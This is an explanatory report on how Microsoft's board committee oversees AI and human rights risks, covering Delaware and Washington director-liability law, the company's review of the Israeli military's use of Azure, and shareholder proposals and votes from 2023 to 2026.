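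The best-known US rules on directors' oversight come from court cases in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about legal compliance. Later rulings made directors liable if they made no real attempt to create such a system, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Ordinary mistakes don't make them liable, so shareholders who sue rarely win.

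*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the most relevant of these cases. Three people died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed because the directors apparently had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about safety, even though it was central to the company's only business.

These rulings do not bind Microsoft's directors, because the company is incorporated in Washington State. Washington law requires directors to act in good faith, with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and in what they reasonably believe to be the company's interests. Directors may rely on reports from executives and committees unless they have reason to doubt those reports. But Washington courts often look to Delaware for guidance, so a judge could well apply similar reasoning.

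Under that reasoning, ESPP and its regular updates would do much to protect the directors from a claim that they had no system at all. A claim that they ignored warnings would depend on what management told them and how the directors responded. Delaware judges have also been much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring lawbreaking than for accepting a bad business risk. Until recently, releasing a dangerous but legal model would have looked like a business risk. Laws such as SB 53 make some AI safety failures illegal, which gives directors a stronger personal reason to ask about them.

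## What the public record shows of the committee at work

New laws may give directors a reason to ask about AI failures, but shareholders cannot read the committee's minutes to find out whether they do. The best evidence outside the minutes would be a dated decision, a review that the committee commissioned and published, or a policy that management changed at the committee's request. A line in the proxy statement about "oversight and guidance" is much weaker evidence.

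### The human rights statement of December 2025

The clearest documented act involving the committee is the full board's approval of Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025) on 2 December 2025. Penny Pritzker signed the report as a director and as the committee's chair.

Pritzker's signature on the report suggests that the board treats human rights as her committee's job, but an outsider can't tell from it whether the committee asked for changes. The report also serves as Microsoft's statement under British, Australian, Canadian and Norwegian laws, most of which deal with forced labour. The British and Australian laws require the board to approve the statement and a director to sign it, so Microsoft would have needed a signature even if the committee had never discussed human rights.

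Microsoft has published nothing comparable for AI alone. The closest is a chapter in the same report on responsible AI, one of the company's five human rights priorities. The board approved that chapter along with the rest of the report. But Microsoft has not said whether or when the committee approved the Frontier Governance Framework or any of the three Responsible AI Transparency Reports.

The most likely explanation is that neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI code requires a director's signature. Microsoft could still ask Pritzker to sign the annual AI report, but a paragraph on what the committee questioned or changed that year would be more useful than her signature.

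### The Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud

The committee's remit covers both human rights and responsible AI, so a dispute involving both is a good test of its conduct. Israel's defence ministry buys AI services from Microsoft, as well as storage and computing on Azure, the company's cloud platform.

In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft responded on 15 May with an unsigned blog post, apparently its first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war, according to Fortune. Microsoft said it had carried out an internal review, hired an outside firm, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.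 ICCR (2025), a coalition of religious and other investors, pointed out that Microsoft had not named the outside firm or defined "harm".

On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone call recordings it had collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit this. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would conduct a formal review, with technical help from a consulting firm.

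The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business data and did not open the military's files. Microsoft explained in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that this was to respect the privacy of customers' content. They found evidence to support parts of The Guardian's account, including information on the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. It continued to supply the ministry with other software, cloud and AI services.

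Microsoft then began to change its procedures. On 5 November, Brad Smith told employees that they could use a new channel to report concerns about how the company develops and deploys its technology. In the same message, which Microsoft filed as *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025), he promised a stronger review before the company signs contracts that carry human rights risks.

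The head of Microsoft's Israeli business, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026. The New Arab's *Microsoft sacks head of Israeli branch* (2026) cited a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had fired him and other senior staff after investigating the branch's work with the ministry. Investors who have followed the case say Microsoft has not publicly linked his departure to the Covington review.

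Microsoft published its final summary on 4 June 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The company listed five areas for improvement:

- reviews before it signs national security contracts
- oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- regular reviews of its rules on acceptable use
- guidance for employees on those rules
- ways for employees to raise concerns

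Microsoft had announced most of these steps before the December 2025 shareholder meeting, as Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft’s Summary-of-Findings Report* (2026) pointed out. The plan to look at security clearances was new, but Microsoft gave few details.

### What management did and what the directors did

Management appears to have run the whole response. Company lawyers directed the internal reviews, Microsoft hired Covington and disabled the services, and Smith informed the staff. Neither his message nor the final summary mentions the board or the committee.

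The directors' documented role in the Israeli case is small. In October 2025 they advised shareholders to vote against a proposal prompted partly by the case, and in December they approved the human rights report, which briefly describes it. Microsoft explains in the report that the committee reviews risks, including human rights concerns, that could damage the trust of customers and the public. The Israeli case fits that description so well that the committee very likely discussed it. But its members may have demanded the second review or merely heard that it had begun, which would be very different kinds of oversight.

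It would help to know who chose Covington and who received its findings. Directors who want their own account of possible wrongdoing often have independent directors hire the law firm and receive its report. The committee had the authority to hire lawyers, but Microsoft's summary reads like an account of a management inquiry. Covington made its suggestions to the company, which is now carrying them out along with its own ideas.

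The case also shows the risk of relying on management for information. A director who read the result of the first review in May would have had little reason to worry. The two reviews addressed somewhat different questions, since the first finding concerned harm to people in Gaza and the second the storage of surveillance data. Still, journalists found the problem before Microsoft did. This is the investors' main complaint, and Microsoft has not really answered it.

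In Microsoft's defence, its refusal to read customers' files protects every customer, including people who need protection from their own governments. Management also can't tell the committee about misuse it can't see. But the committee could ask which signs of misuse appear in the company's business data and who looks for them.

The new procedures may not give the directors more information. Microsoft promised "clearer escalation pathways across subject matter expert teams", which would help staff teams pass problems to one another. It has not described a new way for problems to reach the committee. The company's Trusted Technology group runs the employee reporting channel and passes concerns to "appropriate teams".

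Employees may also hesitate to use the channel. In 2025, Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests over Gaza, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice argued that this looked like retaliation and could discourage others from reporting problems.

### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholder proposals are another possible source of evidence, because the board must respond to them publicly. In December 2023, a proposal asking Microsoft to report on the risks of misinformation and disinformation from its AI received more than 21% of votes. The proposal's backers included Open MIC, a non-profit that organises investor campaigns about technology.

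Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024. Open MIC noted that the report covered some of the issues in the proposal, although Microsoft did not present it as a response. The vote cannot have been the only reason for the report, because Microsoft had promised one in July 2023 as part of its voluntary commitments to the White House.

Open MIC refiled the proposal in July 2024 with the investment firm Arjuna Capital and the campaign group Ekō. It acknowledged that the report explained Microsoft's internal process better than before, but criticised it for giving too few measurements. Microsoft described how it deals with jailbreaks, in which users get around an AI system's safeguards, but not how often they happen. It also gave the number of sensitive uses that employees had reported, but left out the outcomes.

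Open MIC praised one case study as a model for the others. NewsGuard, an outside company, found that the image generator Microsoft Designer produced harmful content in 12% of test scenarios. After Microsoft adjusted the safety settings, the figure fell to 3.6%. A committee could use results like these to judge whether a safeguard works.

All six shareholder proposals failed in December 2025. Microsoft (2025) published the final results, which count only votes for and against.

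| Proposal in 2025 | What it asked Microsoft to report on | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Data operations in human rights hotspots | The effects of putting datacenters in countries with serious human rights problems | 27.48% |
| Human rights due diligence | How well its checks prevent, find and deal with customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | 26.34% |
| AI data usage oversight | The risks of using outside data improperly to develop AI | 13.36% |
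| AI tools for oil and gas | AI and machine learning tools for oil and gas development and production | 8.75% |
| European Security Program | Whether this Microsoft programme could lead to censorship of legitimate speech | 0.79% |
| Censorship in generative AI | How it oversees the risks of religious and political bias in generative AI | 0.69% |

The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, led the proposal on human rights due diligence, the checks a company makes to find and prevent harm to people's rights. Mari Mennel-Bell submitted the datacenter proposal, which focused on Saudi Arabia, for an individual shareholder, Olga Bell Greenbaum D'Angelo. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, campaigned for the proposal on AI data in *The case to vote FOR Proposal 7 on the 2025 Proxy Ballot* (2025).

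In its reply to the AI data proposal, Microsoft's board argued that the company already published information about its training data, that EU and California law would require it to publish more, and that OpenAI was responsible for its own data. Microsoft had also approached investors holding over 35% of its shares to discuss the subject. The board could have argued that ESPP already oversaw the issue and given an example of the committee's work, but its reply did not mention the committee.

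The board opposed the datacenter proposal mainly by citing Microsoft's existing disclosures and human rights checks. Independent experts had assessed the Saudi project, and Microsoft said it could limit the services it offered or the customers it served in risky countries. The board also said Microsoft had explained its policies in more detail each time the proposal returned. That suggests repeated proposals can lead to more disclosure, even when most shareholders vote against them.

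### What the votes can and cannot show

A vote for one of these proposals is a vote for a report, and shareholders can want or reject a report for many reasons. According to PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*, the proposal on bias in generative AI asked how the company "oversees" the risks, which is close to asking whether board oversight works. It won 0.69% of the vote. Some of the other 99% probably disliked the proposal's politics, thought the report would waste money, or followed the board's advice, so the result doesn't show that they had all examined the oversight and found it sound.

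A high vote is no easier to interpret. Investors who know little about what the committee has done could vote for a report on human rights due diligence for different reasons. One might think the committee does excellent work and want to see the evidence, while another might worry about bad publicity.

Director elections come closer to a vote on the committee. In December 2025, Pritzker, its chair, won 99.47% of the vote and its other four members won between 97.71% and 99.49%, while Satya Nadella won 93.46%. About a quarter of the votes favoured a report on human rights due diligence, but almost none went against Pritzker, whose committee is responsible for human rights. Shareholders may not have blamed the committee, or may not have known that it was responsible.

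### The proposals for December 2026

The due diligence proposal returns on 8 December 2026. Its 56 filers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, whereas the 60 filers in 2025 held $80 million.

The filers consider Microsoft's June summary too narrow because it deals mainly with one military unit's misuse and does not discuss compensation or who in the company was responsible. They also object that it gives no insight into the investigation's methods, which is a little unfair, since Microsoft did explain that the reviewers used business data and not the customer's files. The proposal, as published by IPJC, a Catholic peace and justice centre, overstates Microsoft's position by stating that the company "confirmed" The Guardian's claims, when Microsoft accepted only that the evidence supported parts of them.

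The proposal also raises concerns about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which reportedly tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025. Microsoft does not believe that ICE uses its cloud for mass surveillance, but employees have filed internal ethics reports about the agency's use of it. After the Israeli case, the committee would have good reason to ask for those reports as well as management's conclusion.

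In another proposal, the New York State Common Retirement Fund calls for different people to serve as chairman and chief executive (Reed, 2026, *Satya Nadella Holds Microsoft Ceo Role With Chairman Since June 2021*). The fund believes that combining the jobs weakens oversight, while the board argues that Nadella's knowledge of the business makes him the best person to lead it. Microsoft had an independent chairman, John Thompson, from 2014 to 2021. Returning to that arrangement would give ESPP no new powers, but the committee could take disagreements with management to a chairman who did not run the company.

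Shareholders may find it harder to file proposals in future. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US listed companies, has proposed abolishing the rule that requires companies to put qualifying proposals to a vote. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to submit proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The agreement settled a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). If the rule is abolished and Microsoft does not extend the agreement, shareholders will lose one of their few ways to make the directors respond publicly to a specific concern about AI.
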